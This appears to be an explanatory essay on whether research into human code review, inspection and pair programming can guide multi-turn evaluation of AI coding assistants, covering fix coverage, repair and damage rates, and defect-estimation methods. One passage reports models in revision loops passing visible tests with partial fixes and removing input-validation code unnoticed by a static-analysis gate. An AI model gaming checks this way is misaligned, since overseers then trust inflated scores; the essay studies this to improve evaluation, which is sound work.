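# Do code review and pair programming predict how AI coding assistants should be evaluated across turns?

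## The question and the practices compared

Code review and pair programming are ways programmers correct each other's work. In code review, someone other than the author reads the code and reports what looks wrong, and the author revises it. In pair programming, two people write code together at one machine. Researchers have measured what review catches since the 1970s and how pairs perform since at least the 1990s. AI coding assistants, which use large language models to write and edit code on request, now also revise their work over many exchanges with a user. Evaluators have to distinguish mistakes the assistant fixed from mistakes that only changed form. The research on human programmers may help them do this, or may mislead them.

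Suppose an online shop has a function that computes the average value of a customer's paid orders:

```python
def average_paid(orders):
    paid = [o for o in orders if o.paid]
    return sum(o.total for o in paid) / len(paid)
```

A user reports that the page crashes for a customer who has never ordered anything. The assistant stops the crash by adding a line that returns zero when the list of orders is empty. A week later, the page crashes again for a customer whose only order is unpaid. The code divides by the number of paid orders, which can be zero even when the customer has placed an order, and the assistant's fix covered only customers with no orders.

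### The terms

A fault, which many researchers call a "defect" or "bug", is a mistake in the code that makes it behave wrongly on some inputs. Here the fault is the unguarded division. A symptom is a visible sign of a fault, such as the crashed page, an error message or a failing test. One fault can have many symptoms, so a change can remove the reported symptom without fixing the fault. The result is a re-expressed error, in which the fault still causes failures on other inputs or comes back in another form.

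The assistant might instead wrap the division in an error handler that returns zero whenever anything goes wrong. Both customers' pages would then load, but if the shop wanted a blank for people who have never paid, both would be wrong without showing an error. Or the assistant might drop the filter for paid orders and keep its check for an empty list. That would also stop both crashes, but it would make the average wrong for every customer who has some paid and some unpaid orders. This is a regression, meaning behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. A full account of a fix therefore needs at least its coverage (the share of triggering inputs it now handles correctly) and its disruption (the new wrong behaviour it introduces).

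Whether zero or a blank is right depends on the oracle, which is the specification, person or test suite used to decide if the code is right. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Test suites are convenient but imperfect oracles. For example, one that tried only the empty list would have passed the assistant's first fix. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-Together*, a benchmark of multi-turn coding sessions, that a fixed test can be too narrow, requiring an incidental detail of one solution, or too broad, requiring behaviour that no user asked for.

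A held-out test is one that the programmer or model never sees while revising. A student experiment in Müller (2004), *Are Reviews an Alternative to Pair Programming?*, shows why it matters whether a test is held out. Each program had to pass at least 95 of 100 acceptance cases. If it fell short, the students saw the output of the failed cases, corrected the program and tried again, as often as they needed. Müller measured reliability on a much larger set, with 700,000 random cases for a task on the roots of cubic polynomials and 15,000 for a puzzle. Nearly all of this set was held out, except for the 100 acceptance cases, which were drawn from it. A student who patched the program case by case until it passed the acceptance test could still do badly on the rest.

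### Formal inspection

Formal inspection is the most rigid practice in this comparison. Michael Fagan of IBM described it in a 1976 paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, which set out the roles, the steps and the errors to look for. The paper defines an error as "any condition that causes malfunction" or that prevents expected or specified results. This definition is broader than that of a fault, as defined above. Fagan's sample error list includes an opening comment that needs expansion and a redundant check for a space, neither of which makes the program misbehave. Counts of inspection errors and counts of faults are therefore not interchangeable.

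A good team has four people: the designer, the coder, a tester and a moderator (preferably from an unrelated project). The work has five steps, starting with an overview that explains the material to the group. Each member then studies it alone, using checklists and a ranked list of error types found in recent inspections. At the meeting, a reader, usually the coder, talks the team through the material, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. When someone spots an error, the moderator records its type and severity and the meeting moves on. The moderator also writes down any obvious solution, but Fagan forbids searching for solutions because he thinks a team works best with one objective at a time. He limits sessions to two hours because teams find fewer errors after that.

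In the next step, rework, the designer or coder resolves every item in the moderator's written report. In the last step, follow-up, the moderator checks that each item has been resolved. If the rework changed more than five percent of the material, the team meets again and reinspects all of it. Otherwise, the moderator may check the rework alone or call the team back. A round is one pass of review followed by revision. With the five-percent rule, Fagan in effect acknowledged early on that a correction can itself be wrong and that someone other than its author needs to check it.

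### Review of pull requests

Most organisations now use a lighter form of review than Fagan's inspection. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) lists four differences: the newer form is informal, runs through a software tool, doesn't require participants to be present at the same time, and examines a change to the code rather than a whole module. On GitHub, the code-hosting site, the unit of review is the pull request, a proposed code change that others can discuss, revise, and merge or reject. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the author opens the request, collaborators comment on specific lines, automated checks run the tests, and the author updates the change until the reviews and required checks allow a merge.

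Google's internal process, which Sadowski and colleagues studied, is nearly the same. The author prepares a change, looks over the differences and the results of automatic analysis, and sends it to one or more reviewers. They attach comments, only some of which the author must address. The author uploads a new version or replies, and the reviewers can compare any two versions. They approve the change once they have no open comments. Before the change enters the shared code, automated test suites run on it, and a developer must explicitly override any failure.

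As in an inspection, the reviewer here supplies the criticism and the author supplies the correction, but the same reviewers check the rework instead of a separate moderator. A round of review may not include any change to the code, because Sadowski and colleagues count an iteration each time the author sends out replies that resolve open comments, and an author can resolve a comment by arguing with it. The comments also aren't all about faults. An early Google employee told the researchers that the company introduced review mainly to make people write code that others could understand, and that catching bugs was welcome but secondary.

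### Pair programming

Kent Beck, whose Extreme Programming method made pair programming widely known, called it "a dialog between two people simultaneously programming". *Distributed-Pair Programming can work well and is not just Distributed Pair-Programming* (Schenk, Prechelt and Salinger, 2013) starts from this definition. Pair programming is usually described as a driver typing while a navigator watches for slips in the code and flaws in the overall approach. This makes the navigator a kind of reviewer who is present the whole time the code is being written.

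Chong and Hurlbutt, in *The Social Dynamics of Pair Programming*, followed two professional teams over four months and saw no steady division of labour apart from the typing. Partners of similar expertise moved between detail and strategy together, and either might question the design. When one partner knew more, that partner dominated. *Qualitative Analysis of the Teacher and Student Roles in Pair Programming* (2025) describes an extreme case, "backseat driving", in which one developer dictates a method's return type to the other, down to the position of the colon. Zieris and Prechelt (2021), in *Two Elements of Pair Programming Skill*, argue that pairing is a skill separate from programming, and that good pairs notice and repair gaps in each other's understanding. Pairing therefore involves more than one person programming while the other checks, and pairs may differ a good deal in how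 much they check.

Programmers working in a pair correct each other in seconds. In one exchange that Chong and Hurlbutt recorded, one partner remarks that a check is unnecessary and the other deletes the line before they have run anything. Such an exchange has no rounds to count, and nobody records the faults that these remarks prevent. Müller's experiment had to separate code review from pair programming artificially. Students who worked alone could compile their code but not run it until an anonymous reviewer had marked the errors on a printout, while pairs could run theirs from the start.

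### A session with an AI assistant

An assistant session partly resembles a series of review rounds, in which the user asks for something, the assistant returns code, the user objects, and the assistant revises. One request and the code that comes back make up a turn, which may now contain several cycles of error and repair that the user never sees. According to *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding assistant, the model gathers context, acts and verifies, and may chain dozens of actions before it answers. Asked to fix failing tests, it might run the suite, read the errors, edit the files and run the suite again. The user can also type a correction while the model works, and the model reads it within the same turn.

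The correction can come from several sources. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide to repeated work by agents, starts with the simplest case, in which the user checks the result by hand and writes the next request. Or the user can state a goal, and a separate evaluator model sends the assistant back to work until the result meets the goal or the turns run out. A second agent can also review the code. Any result about models that "correct themselves" should be reported with the kind of feedback they received, since a failing test, a person's complaint and another model's opinion carry different information.

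When a correction comes from a user, it is often less informative than a reviewer's. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of logged sessions from open-source developers, sorts users' objections into corrections, rejections and failure reports. The shop's crash was a failure report. In *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark that simulates users, a session can likewise open with a clear symptom and no view of its cause. The shop's user can point only to the page, whereas an inspector who has read the code can point to the line with the division, so the assistant has to find the fault as well as fix it.

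The assistant and an inspection team also differ in memory. The assistant retains the conversation between turns, but when the history grows too long for the model, Claude Code replaces it with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may get lost, so a correction from the second turn may no longer be available at the thirtieth. An inspection team can forget as well, but it can consult the moderator's list.

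| Practice | Who notices the problem | Who changes the code | Who checks the change | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal inspection | The team, at a meeting | Designer or coder | Moderator, or the team again | Error list with types and severities |
| Pull-request review | Reviewers and automated checks | The author | Reviewers and checks again | Comments, successive versions, check results |
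| Pair programming | Either partner | Whoever has the keyboard | Both, as they go | Usually only the finished code |
| Assistant session | User, tests or another model | The assistant | The assistant's own test runs, then the user or an evaluator model | Requests, actions and edits, if someone keeps the log |

Code review and assistant sessions have also begun to overlap. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of agents that run on GitHub's servers, covers sessions in which a developer assigns an issue and the agent works alone until it opens or updates a pull request. People may then review the agent's code much as they would a colleague's.

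### What "predict" could mean

Human practice could predict how to evaluate assistants in three senses, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The boldest claim is that human and model correction follow the same curve when the number of remaining faults, or the share of correct programs, is plotted against rounds of review or turns. If human review removes most faults early and then levels off, the assistant's curve should have about the same shape. Testing this requires a series of measurements for each and a defensible way to match review rounds to assistant turns. Matching them is difficult because one turn can include a dozen private cycles of testing and repair.

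A more modest claim is that the same measures are valid for both the human practices and AI assistants. Fagan's error detection efficiency is the number of errors an inspection finds, divided by all the errors present beforehand. An evaluator can compute that ratio for a model that reviews code, whatever shape the model's curve has. Validity still has to be shown, because the same measure can indicate different things in the two settings. For example, a careful reviewer's silence may mean that few faults are left, while a user may stop objecting either because the code is right or because they have given up.

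The remaining possibility is that correction succeeds under the same conditions for people and models. If it helps people when the checker is independent of the author, or when the report names the faulty line and not just the symptom, the same might help models. Anthropic advises using a reviewing agent with fresh context because the first agent's reasoning has not influenced it. This advice reflects an expectation that independence helps models too, which a controlled comparison would have to confirm.

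One of these claims can be true when another is false. People and models might need the same conditions to improve but do so at quite different speeds, or they might level off at the same point for unrelated reasons. Each claim therefore has to be tested against the evidence separately.

### Why one turn is not enough

Evaluators usually score a coding model by giving it a complete task and running tests on its final code. This method cannot settle any of the three claims, because the user makes no corrections.

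Suppose two assistants each get 60 of 100 tasks right after one turn, then receive the same feedback on all 100. The first fixes 20 of its 40 failures and leaves the rest of its work unchanged, which brings it to 80. The second also fixes 20 but breaks 20 programs that were right, so it stays at 60. Their first-turn scores are the same. Their second-turn scores differ, but those scores can't distinguish the second assistant from one that ignored the feedback, which would also stay at 60. To separate these cases, an evaluator has to follow each task across turns and record which became right and which became wrong. *UserSWE* does something similar by checking, at every turn, both the tests that should start to pass and those that should keep passing.

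Scoring only the end of a long session also hides how much help an assistant needed. Wu and colleagues observe that two assistants can finish with equally good code even though one needed a detailed specification and repeated reminders. Even a complete turn-by-turn record doesn't establish why the code improved, since a second version may be better only because the assistant had a second try. To control for this, evaluators can compare revisions with fresh attempts, written without sight of the earlier solutions. If fresh attempts do as well as revisions with the same resources, the feedback has added nothing.

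## What counts as a fix, and how repeated correction can converge

After changing code to fix a reported bug, programmers usually rerun the program only on the input that failed. Gu, Barr and colleagues (2010) argue in *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?* that this check is too weak, because many inputs can trigger the same bug and a change can break something else. They define what a fix has to achieve, and their definitions apply to an AI assistant's fixes as well as a person's.

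### Coverage and disruption

Gu and colleagues treat a program as a function from inputs to outputs. A bug is the failure of an assertion, a statement that should hold whenever the program runs, such as "the page loads". They distinguish three sets of inputs:

- The triggering inputs make the old program violate the assertion.
- The covered inputs are the triggering inputs on which the new program satisfies it.
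- The disrupted inputs lie outside the triggering set, and the new program gives the wrong output on them.

An ideal fix covers every triggering input and disrupts no input. In the online shop, the triggering inputs are all customers with no paid orders, and the assistant's first fix covered only those with no orders at all. Gu and colleagues define coverage as a set of inputs, so an evaluator who wants a percentage has to choose how to count them. If 150 customers have never ordered and 50 have only unpaid orders, the fix covers 75% of the affected customers, but it covers 50% of the cases if the evaluator writes one test for each kind of customer.

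Gu and colleagues can compare two fixes without percentages. One fix is better than another if it covers everything the other covers and disrupts nothing the other leaves alone. This rule leaves many pairs unranked, for example when one fix covers more but also disrupts more. To give such fixes a single score, an evaluator has to decide how bad a new failure is compared with an old one.

The assertion also has to state the output that the shop wants. If it requires only that the page loads, the error handler from the previous section, which returns zero where the shop may want a blank, covers every triggering input. Those zeros don't count as disruption either, because disruption concerns only inputs outside the triggering set. The fix therefore gets a perfect result on both measures, even if its output is wrong for every triggering input.

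### Three fixes for one bug

Gu and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a bug in Rhino, an open-source JavaScript interpreter written in Java. Rhino didn't support a feature that lets programmers define a fallback method, which the interpreter calls when a program uses a method that doesn't exist. Without the feature, the interpreter raises an error.

The first fix added the feature except for tail calls, which are calls that a function makes as its last step, so it failed on coverage. The programmer had left the comment "no idea what to do if it's a TAIL_CALL" in the code. After the bug was reopened, the programmer removed the exception and added code for tail calls. This second fix covered all the original triggering inputs but failed the regression tests, which check that existing behaviour still works. The third fix resolved the bug and passed those tests. The work took three months,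 although the final patch had fewer than 100 lines. All three fixes handled the input that had first exposed the bug, so rerunning only that input would not have distinguished them.

To find such failures earlier, Gu and colleagues built a tool called Fixation. It traces the failing input's path through the old program and collects other paths close to it. It uses these paths to find which inputs would trigger the bug, then checks whether any of them still cause a failure in the new program. Fixation caught the bad fix in all six cases tested, including one in Ant, a tool for building software, where the programmer had forgotten that a list could be empty. In another case, a mistake caused failures at six points in the code, and the programmer had fixed two of them.

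These were small demonstrations on programs that Gu and colleagues had cut down by hand to use only whole numbers and true-or-false values. Every failure Fixation reports is real, but Fixation can miss bad fixes on paths it doesn't explore.

To measure disruption, they ran the project's tests and then compared the old and new programs on random inputs outside the triggering set. They counted any difference against the fix. This is reasonable when a change is meant only to fix one bug. But a user of an AI assistant may ask for a fix and a new feature in the same turn, and the evaluator then has to separate the differences the user wanted from the ones they didn't.

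### How often fixes fail

Gu and colleagues also looked at how common bad fixes were in Ant, AspectJ (an extension of Java) and Rhino, using bug reports up to July 2009. In these projects' bug tracker, people reopen a bug if the fix fails regression testing or the symptom comes back. Between 4% and 7.25% of all bugs were reopened. After reading the comments on the reopened bugs, the researchers attributed 66% of them in Ant, 73% in AspectJ and 80% in Rhino to a bad fix. Some programmers admitted the mistake in comments such as "Oops, missed one code path." Multiplying these figures suggests that roughly 3% to 5% of all bugs had a bad fix.

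Their headline figure of 9% is a share of all 31,201 bugs in the Apache database. They counted 1,977 bad fixes among the reopened bugs and another 830 reports that duplicated one of these. Without the duplicates, the share is about 6%.

These figures are all undercounts, and Gu and colleagues say they can't tell by how much. A bad fix is counted only if someone notices the failure and reopens the old report. The shop's second customer might file a new report instead, or leave without telling anyone. The percentages are also shares of all reported bugs, presumably including some that nobody tried to fix, so the share of fixes that were bad should be higher. An evaluator who counts an assistant's bad fixes from user complaints will miss some for the same reasons.

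### What one turn can do

Coverage and disruption describe most of the possible results of a turn. The table applies them to the shop, assuming the shop wants zero for customers who haven't paid for anything.

| Outcome | Inputs that triggered the fault | Other inputs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fix | All now right | None newly wrong | The function returns zero whenever there are no paid orders |
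| Partial fix | Some now right | None newly wrong | The function returns zero only when there are no orders |
| Moved fault | Reported symptom gone, but a failure appears in another form | May be unaffected | The function returns an empty value, and the code that formats the amount crashes |
| Regression | Any result | Some newly wrong | The function averages unpaid orders too |
| No change | None now right | None newly wrong | The assistant renames a variable |
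| Return of an old fault | Some inputs fixed in an earlier turn fail again | Any result | A later rewrite deletes the check for an empty list |

A re-expressed error is either a partial fix or a moved fault. A moved fault is easy to miss if the oracle covers too little of the program. In the example, a test of the averaging function would pass, but a test of the whole page would fail.

One turn can have several of these outcomes at once, so *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) reports them separately for a repair agent given a history of small code changes and the result of an automatic search for the change that caused the failure. The agent fixed at least one target failure in 65.1% of attempts and all of them in 46.9%, so about 18% were partial repairs. It also broke previously passing tests in 25.6% of attempts. The same attempt can count as both a full repair and a regression,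 because a full repair only has to fix the target failures.

To recognise the return of an old fault, an evaluator has to keep the earlier versions, or at least rerun every test that has ever failed. A returning fault looks like any other regression if the evaluator compares only the versions before and after a turn.

Old code often comes back in some systems. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examined 121 runs in which one of five language models repeatedly edited programs as part of an evolutionary search. In the median run, about 30% of the added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same line of descent. These returning lines are places to look for faults, but they need not contain any. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to fix code without giving it test results, and some runs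 ended up alternating between a right and a wrong program.

### Two rates and a limit

The simplest way to follow many programs over many turns is to give each one a single verdict, right or wrong, after every turn. Let *c* be the share of programs that are right. The repair rate *r* is the chance that one turn makes a wrong program right, and the damage rate *d* is the chance that it makes a right program wrong. After a turn, the right programs are those that were right and stayed right, plus those that were wrong and became right:

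```text
next c = c(1 − d) + (1 − c)r
```

If each turn repairs 30% of the wrong programs (*r* = 0.30) and damages 5% of the right ones (*d* = 0.05), the share of right programs rises over the first two turns. Starting with 1,000 programs, half of them right, the first turn repairs 150 and damages 25, which leaves 625 right, a share of 0.625. The second turn repairs about 113 and damages about 31, which brings the share to 0.706.

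The gains shrink because fewer wrong programs remain to repair and more right ones are exposed to damage. The share stops changing when the two flows are equal, so that (1 − *c*)*r* = *cd*. Solving for *c* gives the limit:

```text
limit = r / (r + d) = 0.30 / 0.35 = 0.857
```

Subtracting the limit from both sides of the first equation shows that each turn multiplies the remaining distance to it by 1 − *r* − *d*, which is 0.65 here. After *t* turns, starting from a share *c₀*, the result is:

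```text
c after t turns = limit − (limit − c₀)(1 − r − d)^t
```

The share reaches 0.816 after five turns and 0.852 after ten. (If *r* and *d* add up to more than 1, it overshoots the limit and swings back.)

The assistant can keep changing programs after the score levels off. At the limit, about 857 of the 1,000 programs are right and 143 are wrong, and each further turn repairs about 43 and breaks about 43. An evaluator who looks only at the total would miss the breakages that users notice.

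The limit doesn't depend on where the programs start, so the same assistant can help one set of programs and harm another. If 95% are right at the beginning, one turn with the same rates lowers the share to 91.75%, and further turns lower it towards 85.7%. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows that a turn improves the share only if the repair rate exceeds the damage rate multiplied by *c*/(1 − *c*), which is 3 when 75% of the outputs are right and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, even a perfect repair rate can't make up for a damage rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) draws the same conclusion and notes that it matters most for models that already get most answers right. For the strongest coding assistants on easy tasks, the damage rate may therefore matter much more than the repair rate.

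The two rates also distinguish the two assistants from the previous section, which both started with 60 of 100 tasks correct and had an *r* of 0.5. The first broke no correct programs, so if its rates held, it would go from 60 to 80, 90 and 95, and eventually approach 100. The second broke 20 of its 60 correct programs, so its *d* is one third and its limit is exactly 60, where it would stay however many turns it took.

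If the repair and damage rates are steady and *r* + *d* is below 1, a share that starts below its limit rises by smaller and smaller steps and then levels off, whether people or models make the corrections. So if human review and assistant sessions both follow this curve, that would be weak evidence that they work in the same way. It would be better to compare their repair and damage rates, if researchers could measure them for both.

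### Testing the formula

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula with different symbols. Their confidence level, CL, is the chance that a model keeps a right answer (1 − *d*), and their critique score, CS, is the chance that it corrects a wrong one (*r*). Their limit, CS/(1 − CL + CS), is therefore *r*/(*r* + *d*), and their convergence factor, CL − CS, is 1 − *r* − *d*.

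They tested it on eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen-Max, Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B, Mistral-7B-v3 and GLM4-9B. For five turns of revision, they asked each model the question again, showing it only its latest answer, with no test results or criticism. They estimated the starting accuracy and the two rates from a single revision and used these to predict the whole accuracy curve. The prediction closely matched the measured accuracy, which approached the predicted limit without exceeding it.

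Because the rates come from one revision, the formula reproduces that revision's result almost automatically, so the later turns are the real test. The formula did well on those, but only one of the eight datasets, HumanEval, consists of programming problems. The others cover school mathematics, general knowledge, yes-or-no questions and the like. Because of the cost, Yang and colleagues ran only some of the 64 combinations of model and dataset, and all the models are now old.

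The researchers tested particular predictions in further experiments with Llama3-8B. They set the starting accuracy at levels from 0% to 100%, and it always converged to the same value. On mathematics problems, adding "Are you sure?" to the prompt turned a gain in accuracy into a loss. Accuracy fell towards a lower limit, as the formula predicts when a prompt makes a model abandon right answers.

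They also considered a perfect verifier, which stops revision as soon as an answer is right. Right answers then can't become wrong, so *d* is zero and the limit is 100%. With *r* = 0.30 and half the programs right at the start, 65% would be right after one turn, 75.5% after two and about 92% after five.

### Loops that stop when the tests pass

An assistant that revises its code until the tests pass resembles this last case, except that visible tests are an imperfect verifier, and a partial fix can pass them.

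Suppose that 50 of 100 programs are correct at the start and the other 50 fail the visible tests. The assistant revises those 50 until they all pass, but 20% of them are only partly fixed and still fail on inputs the tests don't include. The score is then 100%, although only 90% of the programs are correct. More generally, if *c₀* is the share of programs correct at the start and *p* is the share of repaired programs that are only partly fixed, the share correct at the end is 1 − (1 − *c₀*)*p*. The error in the score is larger when more programs need repair. With the same *p* and only 20% of the programs correct at the start, the score would still be 100%, but only 84% of the programs would be correct.

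An evaluator can't tell from the shape of the score curve that some programs counted as fixed are still wrong. With a visible repair rate of 0.30, the score rises from 50% to 65% and then 75.5%, while the share of programs that are actually correct rises from 50% to 62% and then 70.4%. Both curves level off smoothly, the score at 100% and the true share at 90%. Extra turns can't close this gap, because the loop stops once a program passes the visible tests. Evaluators need held-out tests to detect it. The example is also generous in assuming that every program that passed at the start was correct.

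Other automatic checks can mislead in a similar way. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, describes a study that tested three models, including GPT-4o, in a revision loop. The study added a static-analysis gate, which checks code for known problems without running it. The rate of hidden security degradation rose from 12.5% to 20.8%, because the gate's rules didn't detect when a model removed code that guarded against bad input.

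### When the assumptions fail

The two-rate model treats *r* and *d* as constants, but the repair rate should usually fall over time because easy faults tend to get repaired first. Suppose half of the wrong programs have an easy fault, which the assistant has a 50% chance of repairing each turn, and the rest have a hard fault, which it has a 10% chance of repairing. The average repair rate is 0.30 in the first turn. Ignoring damage, it drops to about 0.24 in the second and 0.19 in the third, even though the assistant is as capable as before, so a forecast based on the first turn would be too optimistic.

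Recent coding models show a drop of this kind. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) tested gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5.4 on real bugs in Python programs. gpt-5.4-mini succeeded in 268 of 449 first attempts (60%), and gpt-5.4 in 365 of 450 (81%). After a failure, a plain retry succeeded only 29.8% of the time for gpt-5.4-mini and 43.5% for gpt-5.4. If all the bugs had been equally hard, retries should have succeeded about as often as first attempts. However, Yang and colleagues found nearly constant rates for Llama3-8B over several turns, so the drop may be small in some settings.

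The damage rate can change too. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that models that kept revising open-ended answers corrected many errors in the first few turns, then turned right answers wrong at an increasing rate. Accuracy can therefore rise and then fall, which can't happen with constant *r* and *d* when *r* + *d* is below 1.

An evaluator also cannot safely apply the rates from one set of tasks to another. Reitich estimated them on arithmetic problems at five levels of difficulty, where Mistral answered again after seeing a worked solution from Llama 3.2. Rates pooled across the levels predicted accuracy on new problems with an average error of about 0.8 percentage points when the mix of levels stayed the same. When he gave all the weight to one level at a time, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points.

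In *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter coding model damaged 4 of 135 correct programs when it saw current test output, but 34 of 135 when the output came from an earlier version of the code. The two rates therefore depend on the tasks and feedback as well as the model.

Another assumption is that only the current verdict matters, not how the program reached it. Yang and colleagues nearly met this assumption by showing the model only its latest answer, but an ordinary assistant session keeps the conversation. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of history on text tasks, such as writing a passage with an exact number of words. After every attempt, an automatic checker told the model which requirements it had missed. Across 19 models, a model that had already repeated an earlier attempt was much less likely to succeed later.

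That pattern could just mean that repetition is common on hard tasks, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They took drafts on which a model was stuck and removed the earlier conversation, keeping only the draft and the feedback. The chance that the next attempt broke out of the repetition rose by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 points for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose by only 11 and 5 points. The history therefore affected what these small models did next, but removing it seldom led to success. The strongest models in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, succeeded on about 99% or more of the tasks, so there were few failures to study.

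Reitich's results suggest that ignoring history can still be a fair approximation. He measured two successive operations on arithmetic problems separately, combined their rates to predict the outcome of both steps, and compared the prediction with what happened. The average gap between the predicted and observed probabilities was 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the sample, but the largest gap for any one group of problems was 13 points.

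Judging each program only as right or wrong is probably the most serious simplification when comparing assistants with human reviewers. An assistant that reduces the failing inputs from 40% to 1% gets the same verdict, "wrong", as one that changes nothing. The verdict also misses new damage to a program that was already wrong, and it can make steady progress look like a sudden improvement. Suppose a program has three independent faults and each turn has a 0.7 chance of repairing each remaining fault. The chance that the whole program becomes right is 0.34 in the first turn. If it is still wrong, the chance is 0.62 in the second, because some faults have usually been repaired by then. The repair rate for programs rises even though the rate for faults stays the same. Studies of human inspection usually count individual faults, so researchers also have to estimate how many the inspectors missed.

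## Repeated human inspection and estimates of the defects left

An inspection team that finds 20 faults in a module doesn't know whether it has found nearly all of them or only half. To help teams decide whether to inspect the code again or pass it on to testing, researchers have looked for ways to estimate how many faults an inspection has missed.

El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, distinguish two reasons for inspecting a document again. Fagan's follow-up checks the author's changes, while reinspection covers the whole document to find defects that the first inspection missed. Most research on estimating the defects left is about reinspection, so it provides little evidence on whether the author's changes were right. El Emam and Laitenberger cite a literature review in which the average inspection found 57% of the defects in code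 and design documents. Even so, companies seldom reinspect, and over half of the respondents to a survey at Hewlett-Packard had never done it.

Some companies compare the number of defects found in an inspection with their historical average. An unusually high number suggests a bad document, and an unusually low number suggests a bad inspection. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) points out that a bad document can pass this check if the inspection was also bad, because the team then finds an ordinary number of defects. Other companies set upper and lower limits on the defects found per page or per line, but inspectors may then look for just enough defects to pass.

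### Estimating from the overlap

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second sample. If half of the marked animals turn up again, the second sample probably contains about half of the population. Code inspection can use the same method. Two people read the same code separately, and a fault that both find counts as recaptured.

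Suppose the first inspector finds 12 faults and the second finds 10, and six faults are on both lists. The second inspector found half of the first inspector's faults. If that is also her success rate on the rest, her 10 faults are half of the total:

```text
estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both
                = (12 × 10) / 6
                = 20
```

Together they found 16 different faults, so about four should be left.

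The formula allows one inspector to be better than the other, but it assumes that they work independently. If they talk while reading, they will find more of the same faults, and the estimate will be too low. If they specialise in different kinds of fault, their findings will overlap less, and the estimate will be too high. An evaluator who used two copies of the same language model as inspectors would probably get an estimate that is too low, because the copies would tend to miss the same faults.

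The formula also assumes that every fault is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose a module has 15 easy faults, which each inspector has an 80% chance of finding, and 15 hard ones, which each has a 20% chance of finding. On average, each inspector finds 15 faults, and about 10.2 are on both lists, so the formula gives a total of about 22 instead of 30. Together the inspectors find about 19.8, so the estimate of the number left is proportionally much worse, at about two instead of about ten. The easy faults produce most of the overlap, which makes the search look more thorough than it was.

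If the inspectors find no faults in common, the formula divides by zero. The statistician Chapman's correction avoids this by adding one to each of the three counts and subtracting one from the result. If one inspector found three faults and the other found four different ones, the estimate would be 4 × 5 − 1 = 19. With so few faults, the estimate is very uncertain, but it is still a sign that the code may need another look.

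### How large the errors are

Briand and colleagues tested several capture-recapture formulas on inspections by software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The inspectors read requirements documents, which describe what a system should do. There were eight documents, counting revised versions separately, each with 15 to 29 known defects. Six to eight people had read each document, so the researchers could use their lists to form every possible team of two or more and compare each team's estimate with the true number of defects.

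The simple formula's estimates were far too low for small teams. Its median error was −45% with two inspectors and −34% with three. For a document with 20 defects, an error of −45% means an estimate of 11. Briand and colleagues concluded that teams of fewer than four shouldn't rely on capture-recapture. For larger teams, they recommended a formula that accounts for some defects being harder to find than others.

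They also tried to correct the estimates for small teams by using the typical error on the other documents. This brought the median error across all documents close to zero, but it worked badly for single documents. Estimates that had been much too low stayed too low, and those that had been nearly right became too high. A team has to decide about one document at a time, so a correction that works only on average doesn't help it much.

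Single estimates can be far too high or far too low. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* therefore describes a procedure for choosing between capture-recapture and a method that fits a curve to the number of inspectors who found each defect. On real inspection data, the procedure was about as accurate as either method alone and avoided the extreme errors.

El Emam and Laitenberger were more optimistic about teams of two. They argued that a wrong estimate can still lead to the right decision. Suppose a company passes a document if the inspectors have found at least 57% of its defects. A team finds 20 of 30 defects but estimates the total at 24, so it believes it has found 83% when it has found 67%. Both figures are above 57%, so the team should pass the document in either case.

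They simulated code inspections with 30 defects under 48 conditions, which varied the skill of the inspectors and the difficulty of the defects, and ran 1,000 inspections for each. Chapman's formula was the best of the six they tried. It usually led to better decisions about whether to reinspect than a policy of never reinspecting, though not when the team was already very effective. In many conditions, its decisions were still right less than 70% of the time. In one condition, each inspector had a 30% chance of finding any given defect. With a threshold of 57%, the formula led to the right decision in 43% of those inspections, compared with 19% for never reinspecting.

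### Asking the inspectors

A team can also ask its inspectors what share of the defects they think they found. An inspector who found 15 defects and thinks these are 75% of the total is estimating that there are 20.

El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, tried this with 30 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany. Each developer used a checklist to inspect one of three C modules and estimated its total number of defects. The modules had 10, 8 and 11 known defects, nearly all of which had been put in by the module's author or another experienced developer. The median error of the estimates was zero. For half of the developers, the error was between −25% and +21%, or an estimate of 7.5 to about 12 for a module with 10 defects. One developer, who usually worked on a different platform,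 estimated far too many.

This is a better result than the simple formula achieved with two inspectors at NASA, but the two studies used different people and different kinds of document. El Emam and colleagues didn't compare the methods on the same inspections. They also didn't find that more experienced developers made better estimates, although with 30 people they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

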